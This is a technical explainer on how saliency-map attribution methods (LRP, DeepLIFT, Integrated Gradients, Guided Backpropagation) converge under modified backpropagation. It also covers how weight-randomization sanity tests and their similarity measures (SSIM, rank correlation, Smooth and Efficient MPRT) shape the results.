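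$$E = Z_1^+ Z_2^+ \cdots Z_n^+\, v$$

Sixt and colleagues proved a theorem about such products. Let $A_1, A_2, \dots$ be non-negative matrices of limited size, none with a column of zeros, whose entries settle towards fixed limits. Exclude the cases where the limit matrix has a column of zeros or two columns at right angles to each other. Then the product tends to a matrix of rank 1, which has the form

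$$A_1A_2A_3\cdots \;\to\; c\,\gamma^{T}$$

for two fixed vectors $c$ and $\gamma$. Applied to any starting vector, this matrix gives $c\,(\gamma^T v)$. The bracket is a single number, so $v$ can change the strength or the sign of the map but not its pattern. Most displays rescale the map, which removes the strength as well.

The proof can be pictured geometrically. The columns of a non-negative matrix all lie in one quadrant (or its equivalent in more dimensions) and span a cone. Multiplying by another non-negative matrix replaces these columns with non-negative mixtures of themselves, which lie inside the old cone. The widest angle between columns therefore never grows. It also can't settle above zero, because each further matrix would still shrink it by at least a fixed proportion, so it must shrink to zero. The only exceptions are the excluded matrices, such as the identity matrix, whose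 columns are at right angles and which leaves every vector unchanged.

Two small matrices show the effect of the signs. The table gives the columns of their powers, which are the maps for the starting vectors $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$.

| Power | Rows (2, 1) and (1, 2): the two maps | Cosine | Rows (2, −1) and (1, 2): the two maps | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) and (1, 2) | 0.8 | (2, 1) and (−1, 2) | 0 |
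| 2 | (5, 4) and (4, 5) | 0.976 | (3, 4) and (−4, 3) | 0 |
| 3 | (14, 13) and (13, 14) | 0.997 | (2, 11) and (−11, 2) | 0 |

After three layers of the first matrix, the maps for two opposing outputs are almost the same. The second matrix only rotates and scales vectors, so the two maps stay as different as they were. As the first matrix is raised to higher powers, its entries keep growing and only the direction of its columns converges. Under the $z^+$-rule, each column sums to 1, so the entries also stay bounded.

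Maps can still converge when the matrices have negative entries. The matrix with rows (2, −1) and (−1, 2) gives cosines of −0.8, −0.976 and −0.997, so its two maps approach the same picture with opposite signs. The α2β1 rule, which counts positive contributions twice and subtracts negative ones once, also has negative entries, and it still converged in the experiments of Sixt and colleagues.

The theorem is about infinite products of matrices, but real networks have a limited number of layers. To test whether convergence happens fast enough to matter in practice, Sixt and colleagues simulated chains of random matrices with the layer sizes of VGG-16. Non-negative chains converged exponentially fast, and after seven multiplications the columns all pointed in the same direction to within rounding error.

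### Why DeepLIFT escapes

DeepLIFT compares the input with a reference, such as a blurred copy of the image, and backpropagates finite differences instead of gradients. It tracks positive and negative scores separately. In a linear layer, the lower positive scores combine the upper positive scores passed through the positive weights with the upper negative scores passed through the negative weights. Positive and negative scores therefore mix at each such layer, and their relative sizes retain information about the upper layers.

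Sixt and colleagues tested this explanation by removing the exchange between the positive and negative tallies. Their ablated version multiplies the positive tally only by positive weights and the negative tally only by negative weights. The positive tally therefore passes through a chain of non-negative matrices. The negative tally effectively does too, because multiplying two matrices that have no positive entries gives a matrix with no negative entries. The ablated version converged, as expected from the theory.

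In the second matrix in the table, the cut replaces −1 with 0, which leaves the rows (2, 0) and (1, 2). The cosines between the columns of the new matrix's first three powers are 0.45, 0.71 and 0.83, compared with 0 for the original matrix.

### Measurements on three networks

Sixt and colleagues compared the methods on 200 validation images. They used VGG-16, ResNet-50 (a 50-layer network with skip connections) and a six-layer network for CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny colour photographs in ten classes.

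Their random-logit test leaves the network intact and compares the map for the correct class with the map for a randomly chosen class. The SSIM between the two maps was very close to 1 for the converging methods and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. On one photograph, VGG-16's α1β0 maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were practically identical.

The weight randomization test split the methods into the same two groups. The converging methods' maps stayed similar to the originals even after randomizing some convolutional layers. With the α1β0 rule, randomizing the last layer sometimes reversed the sign of the whole map, as the theorem allows. Sixt and colleagues therefore compared the original map with both the new map and its negative, and kept the higher similarity.

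The third measurement, cosine similarity convergence, tracks the loss of information from layer to layer. It replaces the scores at an upper layer with two random vectors, propagates both backwards using the method's rule, and measures the cosine between the results at each lower layer. A cosine of 1 means that the layers in between have mapped both vectors to the same direction.

Nearly all the modified backpropagation methods reached a cosine of at least 0.99. They included Guided Backpropagation and DeconvNet, which the theorem does not cover because a ReLU in the backward pass is not a matrix multiplication. PatternAttribution, which weights each connection by an estimate of the signal in the data, also reached this level, though Sixt and colleagues had only partial theoretical arguments for it. On the small CIFAR-10 network, the median for the α1β0 rule was above 0.999999, so six layers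 were enough for convergence. DeepLIFT and the basic LRP rule, which keeps all the signs, did not converge. An LRP rule with much heavier negative weighting, α5β4, converged less on VGG-16, but its maps were noisy.

In convolutional layers, Sixt and colleagues computed the cosine separately at each location and reported the median. A high median means the upper layers cannot change which details appear at a location, though they may still change how bright one location is relative to another.

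### Convolutions, skip connections and mixed rules

Taken literally, the theorem excludes many single convolutional layers, because two units that look at separate patches share no inputs and so have orthogonal columns. But a few layers of 3 by 3 filters together connect each upper unit to a wide area, and multiplying those layers into one matrix before applying the theorem can remove the orthogonality. Sixt and colleagues expect convolutional layers to converge more slowly across the whole image than fully connected ones. Layers with 1 by 1 filters converge only within each location, because they never mix locations.

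Skip connections also slow convergence without stopping it. They add the identity matrix to each layer's matrix, which keeps the columns further apart. Adding the identity to a 2 by 2 matrix whose entries are all 0.1 gives columns with a cosine of 0.18. The cosine rises to 0.50 after three such blocks and 0.95 after ten. In practice, the converging methods still converged on ResNet-50, which has skip connections.

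LRP's developers had already noticed that α1β0 maps hardly depend on the class, and proposed combining different rules. The composite version uses a signed rule in the fully connected layers at the top and a mostly positive rule in the convolutional layers. On VGG-16 its maps changed with the weights, but Sixt and colleagues found that mostly local brightness changed. Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, describe the result as a fixed picture multiplied by a coarse grid. If the last convolutional layer has 8 by 8 locations, the upper layers can adjust the brightness of 64 regions, while the convolutional layers determine the details.

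The composite rule did not prevent global convergence on ResNet-50. That network averages over all locations before its only fully connected layer, so every location receives the same vector from the layers above. Its last convolutional layers have 7 by 7 locations, and a few 3 by 3 filters connect nearly all of them.

The mathematics behind LRP does not require positive-only rules. Deep Taylor Decomposition derives each rule by approximating a layer around a reference point that the user chooses. Sixt and Landgraf proved that if the reference points stay constant for small changes of the input, the method reduces to the gradient multiplied by the distance from the reference. If the reference points vary with the input, the user can choose them to justify any map.

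### The reply from LRP's developers

Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, tested attribution methods on computer-generated scenes of simple objects. A network answered questions such as what colour an object is, so the experimenters knew which object mattered. On questions about one object, LRP maps made with the α1β0 rule in every hidden layer put an average of 85% of their total score on that object. The average was 71% for Integrated Gradients, 58% for Guided Backpropagation and 49% for gradient maps.

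Arras and colleagues also argued that maps for different classes may rightly look alike. An image classifier detects all the important features in a picture, whatever class it chooses, and only the last layer combines them into separate class scores. In a later version of their work, quoted by Sixt and Landgraf, they suggested that the convergence problem may become predominant only in networks with a very large number of layers.

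Sixt and Landgraf rebuilt the experiment with a network of similar accuracy and compared 1,000 α1β0 maps. Changing the question moved the highlight to other objects, but requesting the map for a wrong answer to the same question did not visibly change it. They attribute this to the architecture, which feeds the question into the middle of the network. A new question changes the forward-pass activations of the layers above that point, which the α1β0 rule uses. The choice of answer enters only at the top, and the backward pass loses that information there.

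Both findings hold, but they concern different questions. The α1β0 map usefully located the object that the network needed. It could not show why the network answered "cube" rather than "sphere", and it would probably stay the same if someone retrained the last layers to swap the two words. The appeal to great depth is weak because convergence was nearly complete in the six-layer network. The point about shared features is better, and Binder, Weber and colleagues developed it in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) into an argument that even faithful maps should change only partly. Shared features can explain why maps are similar, but they hardly explain maps that are almost identical for a cat and a dog.

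### The imprint of the input

Methods that keep the signs can avoid the rank-1 problem and still produce maps that resemble the input image, because many of them multiply by the input. If a pixel's gradient $u_i$ is random and symmetric around 0, the signed score $x_i u_i$ averages 0, but its absolute value averages $|x_i|\,\mathbb{E}|u_i|$.

The size of the effect is easy to work out for a black-and-white drawing in which a fraction $q$ of the pixels have the value 1 and the rest 0. Let $u$ and $v$ be independent Gaussian vectors, standing for the gradients of two unrelated networks. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two absolute maps is then

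$$\text{corr}\big(|x\odot u|,\;|x\odot v|\big) = \frac{\frac{2}{\pi}(1-q)}{1-\frac{2}{\pi}\,q}$$

When white strokes cover a fifth of the picture, the correlation between the absolute maps is 0.58, although the networks have nothing in common. The correlation between the signed maps is 0. Swapping black and white makes $q = 0.8$ and lowers the absolute correlation to 0.26, so part of the similarity depends on which colour has the value zero. In a real network, the gradients of neighbouring pixels are not independent, so the exact figures would differ.

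Adebayo and colleagues list Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and the ε-rule of LRP among the methods that approximate the product of input and gradient. DeepLIFT can therefore pass the random-logit test while its absolute-value maps still show the outline of the input.

### LRP in transformers

Recent work applies LRP mainly to transformers, the architecture behind large language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each as a vector. Its attention layers mix information between tokens by taking weighted averages of value vectors, using weights from a softmax.

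The LRP rules for transformers mostly keep the signs. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) describes one approach that treats the attention weights as constants and passes relevance unchanged through each activation function. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) writes LRP as $x \odot \widetilde{\nabla}_x z$, the input multiplied by a gradient with altered rules at the nonlinear, attention and normalization layers. The matrices multiplied to compute this gradient can have negative entries, so the rank-1 theorem does not apply. But the scores still include the factor $x$, so if the gradient were random, a token with a longer vector would tend to get a larger absolute score whatever the network had learned.

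The scores these rules produce can also depend on how a programmer arranged the calculation, even when the output is the same. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng et al., 2025) examines AttnLRP, which splits relevance equally whenever two quantities are multiplied. For the product $2 \times 3 \times 4 = 24$, multiplying the first two numbers first gives scores of 6, 6 and 12, while multiplying the last two first gives 12, 6 and 6. The paper also reports that in BERT, an older language model, treating the attention weights as constants brought the scores closer to the effect of removing each token, especially in the middle and later layers.

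Attention Rollout, an older method, comes much closer to meeting the theorem's conditions. Its explanation is the product of the attention matrices of successive layers. These matrices have non-negative entries, and each row sums to 1. If the product approaches rank 1, its rows therefore become equal and every token gets the same map. Another attention layer only averages these equal rows, which leaves them unchanged, so later layers no longer affect the map.

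## How the choice of similarity measure changes the result

Anyone who runs a weight randomization test has to decide whether to keep the signs of the scores, how to scale the two maps, and how to measure their similarity. These choices can turn a fail into a pass for the same network and attribution method. The dispute over these choices began with Integrated Gradients.

### Signs and shared zeros

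Sundararajan and Taly, who helped develop Integrated Gradients, repeated the test on 50 MNIST images. The rank correlation between maps from the trained and randomized networks stayed close to 1 when the maps used absolute values, but fell to 0 when they kept their signs.

A linear model with three input features shows how large the difference can be. If the input is (3, 2, 1) and the baseline is zero, each feature's score is its value times its weight.

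| | Weights (1, −1, 1) | Weights (−1, 1, −1) | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed map | (3, −2, 1) | (−3, 2, −1) | −1 |
| Absolute map | (3, 2, 1) | (3, 2, 1) | +1 |

For every input, whatever raises one model's output lowers the other's. The absolute maps show none of this difference because they only reproduce the input.

A signed correlation of −1 differs from 0 because it means that the pattern has survived with its signs reversed. If randomization reverses the map for half of the images and leaves it unchanged for the rest, the average correlation is 0 and the method seems to pass. Maps made with LRP's α1β0 rule can reverse in this way.

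Black pixels cause a separate problem. They make up nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image, and with a black baseline Integrated Gradients gives them a score of exactly zero in any network. In an absolute ranking, they tie for last place in both maps. Suppose a fraction $z$ of the pixels scores zero in both maps, and the remaining scores are positive and unrelated. If tied pixels share their average rank, the rank correlation in a large map is about

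$$\rho \approx \frac{3z}{3z + (1-z)^2}$$

If two maps agree only on which background pixels are zero, the Spearman correlation of their absolute values is still 0.86 when half the pixels are zero and 0.98 when 80% are. Sundararajan and Taly saw the same effect in a simulation with random vectors the length of an MNIST image. In a signed ranking, the zeros fall between the negative and positive scores, and they do not inflate the correlation if both signs are about equally common.

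Sundararajan and Taly then left out the black pixels and compared the absolute scores of the strokes. The correlation dropped sharply after they randomized the output layer, and levelled off at about 0.4. As a baseline, they multiplied the images by pairs of unrelated random vectors and got an average correlation of 0.42. The plateau is therefore what unrelated networks would produce, but anyone who expects unrelated maps to score 0 would mistake it for evidence of similarity.

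Their reply covered only Integrated Gradients on MNIST. They argued that the 2018 workshop paper had failed to show that attribution methods are untrustworthy, but did not argue that the methods are trustworthy. They also accepted that people look at pictures rather than numbers, and proposed showing positive and negative scores in separate channels. In their pictures made this way, parts of a handwritten 8 switched from positive to negative as the randomization went on.

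Researchers still disagree about when to keep the signs. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) varies the treatment by method, taking absolute values for SmoothGrad, keeping only positive scores for GradCAM and leaving the signs of Integrated Gradients unchanged. *Playing the network backward* (2026) compares absolute values for every method because the sign may follow a different convention in the original and the randomized network. It is probably safest to test the map in the form people will use. For example, if a doctor's software displays absolute scores, a pass with signed scores provides little assurance.

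### Scaling the maps

Scaling a map usually removes the overall size of its scores. Sundararajan and Taly found that the sum of the Integrated Gradients scores approached 0 as they randomized more layers, but their pictures did not show the drop because they had stretched each map to cover the full range of brightness. Size is a doubtful sign of sensitivity, though, because it also depends on the choice of random weights. Weights with a standard deviation of 0.01 weaken the signal from layer to layer, which probably explains part of the drop.

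Scaling can also move the zero point. Mapping the smallest score to −1 and the largest to 1 turns $(3, -2, 0)$ into $(1, -1, -0.2)$, so a pixel that contributed nothing now seems to count slightly against the class. Dividing by the largest absolute value gives $(1, -0.67, 0)$, which keeps zero at zero. Both methods leave a signed ranking unchanged, but they can give different results for SSIM or for rankings by absolute value. Later papers differ on which scaling *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* used. Hedström and colleagues report that it used the minimum and maximum, while Binder and colleagues report that it used the largest absolute value.

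With either formula, a single extreme pixel sets the scale for the whole map. Suppose randomization changes only one pixel, whose score becomes ten times the largest score elsewhere. Dividing by the maximum then shrinks all the other scores tenfold. In windows far from that pixel, the pattern is exactly as before, but the contrast factor of SSIM falls to about

$$\frac{2 \times 0.1}{1 + 0.1^2} \approx 0.20$$

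The method now looks highly sensitive because of one pixel. Binder and colleagues point out that the maximum is an unstable statistic, which for normally distributed scores keeps growing as the number of pixels increases. They divide a map of height $H$ and width $W$ by its root mean square instead:

$$A'_{hw} = \frac{A_{hw}}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{h',w'} A_{h'w'}^2}}$$

If every score in a 224 by 224 map has size 1 and one of them rises to 10, this divisor changes by only 0.1%. Binder and colleagues preferred it to the standard deviation, which measures distance from the map's mean, because the meaningful reference point is zero, where a pixel contributes nothing. Their formula doesn't confine scores to a fixed range, so it suits numerical comparison better than display. It also discards the overall size of the scores, as the older formulas do.

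### Why noise gets the best score

Even with careful scaling, noisy maps have an advantage. Binder and colleagues considered matching windows $A$ and $B$ from the maps of two different networks, with fixed means and a covariance that is zero or positive. Their Theorem 1 states that the expected absolute SSIM is lowest when the covariance is zero, and that this lowest value is at most

$$\frac{C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

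The proof follows from the formula for SSIM. The brightness factor depends only on the means and cannot exceed 1. The numerator of the contrast factor is $2\sigma_{AB} + C_2$, which is smallest when $\sigma_{AB} = 0$. Independent random noise has zero covariance, so a method that draws a new random map each time gets the best possible score.

The following values assume equal means and $C_2 = 0.0036$, a common setting for maps scaled to between −1 and 1.

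| Variance of each window | Covariance | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.51 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.018 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 0.64 |

The row with an SSIM of 0.51 could describe a method whose maps carry no useful information about the weights. This would happen if half the variance of each map came from a fixed picture and half from fine noise that differs for every set of weights. Two such maps would each have a variance of 0.1, and their covariance would be 0.05. Without the noise, the SSIM would be 1 and the method would clearly fail the sanity check.

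The last row shows the opposite bias, which may have contributed to GradCAM's high SSIM in the 2018 experiments. When a window has little contrast, the constant $C_2$ dominates, so SSIM is high even for unrelated maps.

Other measures also favour noise. Binder and colleagues proved a similar result for Spearman's rank correlation, whose lowest value is 0 when the covariance is not negative. They also considered the mean squared difference between maps that are each scaled by their root mean square. If both maps have a mean of zero, this difference is $2 - 2\sigma_{AB}$, so unrelated noise scores 2. Gradient maps and Integrated Gradients scored close to 2 in their experiments.

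Adebayo and colleagues' comparison with random noise showed only that high scores indicate real similarity. A low score is ambiguous because it can come from a method whose maps depend closely on the model's weights or from one whose maps are mostly noise.

Gradient maps are deterministic for a given network and input, so any change after randomization comes from the weights. The theorem is consistent with this, but it undermines ranking methods by how much their maps change. Binder and colleagues warn that tuning an attribution method to do well on the test may lead to choosing a noisier one.

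### Why gradients of deep networks resemble noise

Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, built random networks with a single number as input and 200 ReLUs in each layer. They computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the gradient changed gradually between neighboring inputs. With 24 layers, it resembled white noise, and its value at one input could hardly be predicted from its value at the previous one.

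The reason lies in how the gradient adds up. Each path through the network contributes the product of the weights along it, but only if every ReLU on the path is active. Suppose each input activates half of the units in every layer, and any two inputs have a quarter of the units active in common. Over $L$ layers, one input opens a fraction $(1/2)^L$ of the paths, and a fraction $(1/4)^L$ is open for both inputs. Different paths have unrelated random products, so only the common paths make the two gradients similar. Their correlation is

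$$\frac{(1/4)^L}{(1/2)^L} = \frac{1}{2^L}$$

Without skip connections, the correlation falls to about 0.001 after ten layers. With skip connections, it declines more slowly, as $(3/4)^L$ for $L$ layers, and is about 0.06 after ten. If the network also uses batch normalization, the correlation declines only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{L}$.

This theory supports Binder and colleagues' argument only indirectly. It describes fully connected networks before training, and Balduzzi and colleagues expected the effect to weaken as a network learns. It also compares different inputs to one network, while the weight randomization test compares one input in two networks. Still, a gradient that changes abruptly between nearly identical images must depend on fine details of which ReLUs are active, and new weights change those details everywhere. If this noise is why gradient methods appear to do well on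 the test, they should do worse once it is removed.

### Smooth MPRT

Hedström and colleagues tested this prediction with a variant of the weight randomization test, which they call MPRT, for Model Parameter Randomisation Test. Their Smooth MPRT adds random noise $\eta_j$ to the image $N$ times, averages the maps for each network and then compares the averages:

$$q_{\text{smooth}} = \text{sim}\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} E(x+\eta_j;\theta),\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} E(x+\eta_j;\tilde\theta)\Big)$$

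$\theta$ stands for the trained weights, $\tilde\theta$ for the partly or fully randomized ones, and sim for the similarity measure, here SSIM. The procedure amounts to applying SmoothGrad to every method before the test.

They applied it to seven attribution methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They randomized the network from the input upwards, as Binder and colleagues had suggested, because this order disrupts the network's features more thoroughly. With 50 noisy copies of each image, SSIM rose strongly for gradient methods, as predicted, but barely changed for Guided Backpropagation and LRP with the $z^+$-rule.

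| Network | Largest SSIM gap between methods, original test | With Smooth MPRT |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | about 0.38 | about 0.34 |
| ResNet-18 | about 0.50 | about 0.46 |

Averaging narrowed the gap between methods in the direction Binder and colleagues' account predicts, but only by about a tenth. Too few samples is unlikely to be the reason, since the results changed little between 50 and 300 copies. Noise exaggerates the difference that Adebayo and colleagues reported between gradient methods and Guided Backpropagation, but on this evidence it does not explain all of it.

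Smooth MPRT needs at least 50 times as many maps, and adding noise may make no sense for some kinds of data, such as climate records. It also blurs the distinction between a method and its SmoothGrad version. Hedström and colleagues also raise a more basic concern, that a test of the averaged map may not represent what people use if they will see the noisy one.

### Efficient MPRT

The other repair avoids comparing maps pixel by pixel. Efficient MPRT computes one map from the trained network and one from the fully randomized network, and measures how much more complex the map has become. It sorts the scores of each map into $B$ bins and calculates the entropy of the resulting histogram:

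$$\xi(E) = -\sum_{i=1}^{B} p_i \log p_i, \qquad q_{\text{efficient}} = \frac{\xi(\tilde E) - \xi(E)}{\xi(E)}$$

where $p_i$ is the share of pixels in bin $i$, $E$ is the original map and $\tilde E$ the map after randomization. Entropy is low when most pixels fall into a few bins and highest when they spread evenly over all of them. If 90% of the scores in the original map fall into one bin and 10% into another, the entropy is 0.33 (using natural logarithms). If randomization makes the split even, the entropy rises to 0.69 and $q_{\text{efficient}}$ is about 1.1.

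A randomized network gives less decisive answers, so Hedström and colleagues expected a faithful saliency map to become less orderly after randomization. Their measure compares the map's entropy before and after randomization. It no longer rewards pure noise, because a random map has about the same high entropy both times and scores close to 0.

Efficient MPRT's histogram ignores where the pixels lie, so the test would record no change if randomization moved the highlighted region from the bird to the sky but kept the same mix of scores. It is also questionable whether maps should become more complex, since uncertainty about the class is different from variety among pixel scores. Hedström and colleagues plotted the entropy of the networks' outputs alongside that of the maps, and for no attribution method did the maps' entropy closely follow the outputs' entropy.

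Tests of Efficient MPRT covered ten attribution methods and a random control, using VGG-16 and ResNet-18 on ImageNet, and LeNet, a small convolutional network, on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Efficient MPRT ranked Guided Backpropagation above the gradient map and SmoothGrad, the reverse of the 2018 result. One likely reason is that gradient maps are already noisy in a trained network, so randomization can raise their entropy only slightly. Guided Backpropagation maps start out clean, and Nie and colleagues found that the background reappears in them when the convolutional layers are random. The new ranking therefore reflects the method's dependence on the lower layers and does not contradict its failure at the upper ones.

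No method ranked first on every task, and LRP with the ε-rule, GradCAM and SmoothGrad each ranked below the random control in some settings, though by small margins. The number of bins is another arbitrary choice. Hedström and colleagues chose 100 by experiment after two standard statistical rules gave inconsistent results.

### How reliable the variants are

Hedström and colleagues compared the tests by disturbing the images and the network weights, first slightly and then severely. A reliable test's scores and rankings should barely change after a slight disturbance and clearly change after a severe one. They combined these criteria into a reliability score between 0 and 1 and calculated it for four sets of attribution methods on each network. The table gives the average over the four sets.

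| Data and network | Original test | Smooth MPRT | Efficient MPRT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Fashion-MNIST, LeNet | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.61 |

Efficient MPRT had the highest score in 9 of the 16 comparisons, Smooth MPRT in the other 7 and the original test in none, but most of the margins were small. Efficient MPRT had a clear lead only on MNIST, and on ImageNet the three tests scored almost the same. In the set made up of the gradient map, gradient times input and LRP with the $z^+$-rule, Smooth MPRT scored below the original test on all four networks. The reliability score measures how consistently a test behaves, so a high score does not guarantee that the test favours maps that explain the network well.

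Efficient MPRT's main practical advantage is that it needs only two maps per image. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) uses it to evaluate attribution methods on satellite and aerial images.

### Reading the result as yes or no

Both groups of critics recommend caution about ranking methods. Binder and colleagues would use the similarity score only to decide whether randomization affects a map at all, not to choose between two methods that pass. Hedström and colleagues found that randomization changed the maps of every method they tested to some degree, so all of these methods, including Guided Backpropagation, pass by this criterion.

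Treating the test as pass or fail avoids rewarding noise, but it rules out very few methods. It would reject an edge detector but accept a method that responds weakly to one early layer. Randomizing the whole network at once also hides which weights produced the change. For debugging the upper layers, the useful pass-or-fail test is whether the map changes when only those layers are randomized. The modified backpropagation methods that Sixt and colleagues studied still do badly on that test.

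### Recent results that depend on the measure

There is still no standard similarity measure. The systematic review *Unifying VXAI* (2025) allows SSIM, correlation or any other suitable measure. Papers that report several measures show how much the choice affects the result.

*qZACH-ViT* (2026) compares maps from an image transformer before and after full randomization. It reports their cosine similarity, rank correlation and the overlap between the top 10% of regions in each map. The overlap would be about 0.10 by chance.

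| Method | Cosine | Rank correlation | Top-10% overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's built-in map | 0.963 | −0.163 | 0.109 |
| RISE | 0.999 | −0.076 | 0.096 |
| Attention Rollout variant | 0.861 | 0.158 | 0.259 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.628 | 0.086 | 0.225 |

RISE, which scores regions by hiding random parts of the image, fails almost completely by cosine similarity and passes by the other two measures. Smooth maps with positive scores cause this conflict. The two-region maps $(1.0, 1.1)$ and $(1.1, 1.0)$ have a cosine of 0.995 because both consist mostly of the same constant, yet their regions rank in opposite order. In the table, the top regions of Integrated Gradients overlap more than twice as often as chance, and more than those of RISE or the built-in map. This contradicts *qZACH-ViT*, which describes Integrated Gradients as the most clearly sensitive method on all four of its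 measures.

In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), maps from a method called SplitLRP were compared before and after the last layers of VGG-16 were randomized. The two sets of maps had a rank correlation of about 1.00 and a similarity of edge directions of about 0.99, but an SSIM of only 0.45 to 0.56. A change in contrast alone could explain this, since it lowers SSIM without changing the ranking. The lower SSIM is therefore poor evidence that the method responds to what those layers have learned.

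Dropping SSIM doesn't necessarily avoid its problems. *Playing the network backward* leaves it out, citing Binder and colleagues, and reports absolute rank correlation and the similarity of edge directions. But Binder and colleagues' proof about noise also applies to rank correlation, and taking absolute values brings back the input's influence on the maps. Two methods gave a constant map for the fully randomized ResNet-50, whose output no longer depended on the image regions, and the paper assigned these maps a similarity of 0 by convention.

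Comparing randomized models with one another can make any of these measures easier to interpret. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains models of the Earth system, randomizes the weights with five seeds and compares the random models' maps with the trained model's maps and with one another. Any similarity between two random models' maps must come from the input, the architecture or the attribution method, because neither model has learned anything. For Integrated Gradients, the trained model's maps were always less similar to the random models' maps than the random models' maps were to one another. Training therefore changed the maps more than a new set of random weights would, and this conclusion doesn't require choosing a correlation threshold.

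## What a network keeps when its top layers are randomized

When only a network's top layers are randomized, its lower layers still compute the features they learned in training. Binder and colleagues argue that a faithful map should therefore change only in part, and that a method whose map changes completely may be noisy.

Binder and colleagues began with a conflict between two tests. On three ImageNet classifiers, they replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions of each image, one after another, with blurred copies and recorded how far the class probability fell. It fell further when the scores came from Guided Backpropagation or several versions of LRP than when they came from the gradient map, gradient times input or Integrated Gradients. The weight randomization test had favoured the gradient methods. The effect of noise, which lowers SSIM, partly explains the conflict, but Binder and colleagues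 also examined what the randomized network retains.

### Pixels that the lower layers ignore

Split the network into the untouched lower layers $\phi$ and the randomized upper layers $g$, whose weights are $\theta_R$:

$$f(x, \theta_R) = g(\phi(x), \theta_R)$$

If changing a pixel has no effect on $\phi(x)$, it cannot affect the output either, whatever the weights in $g$. A faithful method should give that pixel a score of zero both before and after randomization.

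Suppose the lower layers turn three pixels into two features, $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$. If the output layer weights these features by 2 and 1, the gradient is $(3, 1, 0)$. Random weights of −1 and 2 change it to $(1, -3, 0)$. Different output weights can give the first two pixels any scores, but the third pixel's score is always zero.

Binder and colleagues illustrated the effect with VGG-16, keeping the layers up to layer 12 and randomizing the rest with five seeds. They drew LRP maps for three photographs. The outline of a fish, the contours of fingers, a golf ball and a flagstick stood out before and after randomization, while the surface of a lake and the grass stayed faint. They also drew maps for the sum of the activations at layer 12, which involves no upper layers, and the lake and grass were faint in those maps too.

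The argument holds for pixels that the lower layers ignore completely, but the lake and grass were only less relevant, and a random upper layer could in principle amplify a weak response. The version of LRP in this experiment also gave extra weight to positive contributions in the convolutional layers, so some of the stable detail may come from LRP's rules.

Ignored pixels also raise the absolute rank correlation between two maps, just as the black pixels of MNIST do for Integrated Gradients.

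As the three-pixel example shows, the ordinary gradient also gives ignored pixels a score of zero. Both methods keep these zeros after the top layers are randomized, so the zeros can't explain why gradient maps change so much more than Guided Backpropagation maps. That difference must come from the pixels the network responds to.

### Skip connections carry the old answer past the new weights

In a network with skip connections, a randomized layer may contribute only a small part of the signal. Binder and colleagues randomized one convolutional layer at a time in ResNet-34, which has skip connections, and plotted its 1,000 class logits before and after. They tested four layers at different depths on three photographs, and the old and new logits were clearly correlated.

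They then examined the last convolutional layer. Randomizing it barely changed the LRP map for the correct class. To find out why, they drew separate maps for the two routes through the block that contains the layer. The map for the skip connection stayed practically the same. The map for the route through the random weights changed strongly, but that route contributed less, so the total hardly changed. The new weights had therefore affected the LRP attributions, and the stable total reflected the network's outputs, which had also stayed similar.

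If the layers above the block are approximately linear, the output is a sum of two terms:

$$\hat f(x;\theta_R) = A(x;\theta_R) + B(x)$$

Only $A$ depends on the random weights, so an attribution method that computes the map of a sum by adding the maps of its terms must leave the map of $B$ unchanged.

A simple calculation gives a rough idea of how much similarity to expect. Suppose the old and new versions of $A$ are uncorrelated with each other and with $B$ across the classes, and have the same variance. The correlation between the old and new logits is then

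$$\frac{\text{Var}(B)}{\text{Var}(A) + \text{Var}(B)}$$

If the skip connection accounts for 80% of the variance, the correlation between the network's original and randomized outputs is 0.8. A saliency map that changed completely would then misrepresent the network, because its output was mostly preserved.

This argument applies to randomizing a single layer that has a skip connection around it. The usual cascade starts with ResNet's output layer, which has no skip connection around it. Once that layer is randomized, it combines all the features it receives using random weights, including those carried by earlier skip connections. Hedström and colleagues found that ResNet-18's accuracy fell to about 0.001, chance level for 1,000 classes, after the first step of the cascade. Skip connections therefore cannot justify an unchanged map at that step.

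### Strong features under random weights

The third part of the argument applies to ReLU networks with or without skip connections. Random weights are equally likely to favour any feature, so features with large activations (output values) tend to contribute most to the next layer.

Theorem 2 of Binder and colleagues makes this precise for one unit in the first randomized layer. Take a strong group $X_L$ and a weak group $X_S$ of its inputs, with every activation in the strong group at least $K$ times as large as any in the weak group. Draw all the weights independently from a normal distribution with mean 0, and let $C_L$ and $C_S$ be the groups' total contributions, the sums of weight times activation. Given that the strong group's contribution is positive,

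$$P(C_S \ge C_L \mid C_L > 0) \;\le\; \frac12 - \frac1\pi\arctan\!\left(\frac{K}{\gamma}\right), \qquad \gamma = \sqrt{\frac{|X_S|}{|X_L|}}$$

where $|X_S|$ and $|X_L|$ are the numbers of features in the groups. The right-hand side is the tail of a Cauchy distribution, which describes the ratio of two independent normal variables with mean 0. The published theorem equates the probability with this tail, but Binder and colleagues' proof establishes only an upper bound, because it replaces the individual activations with the smallest strong one and the largest weak one.

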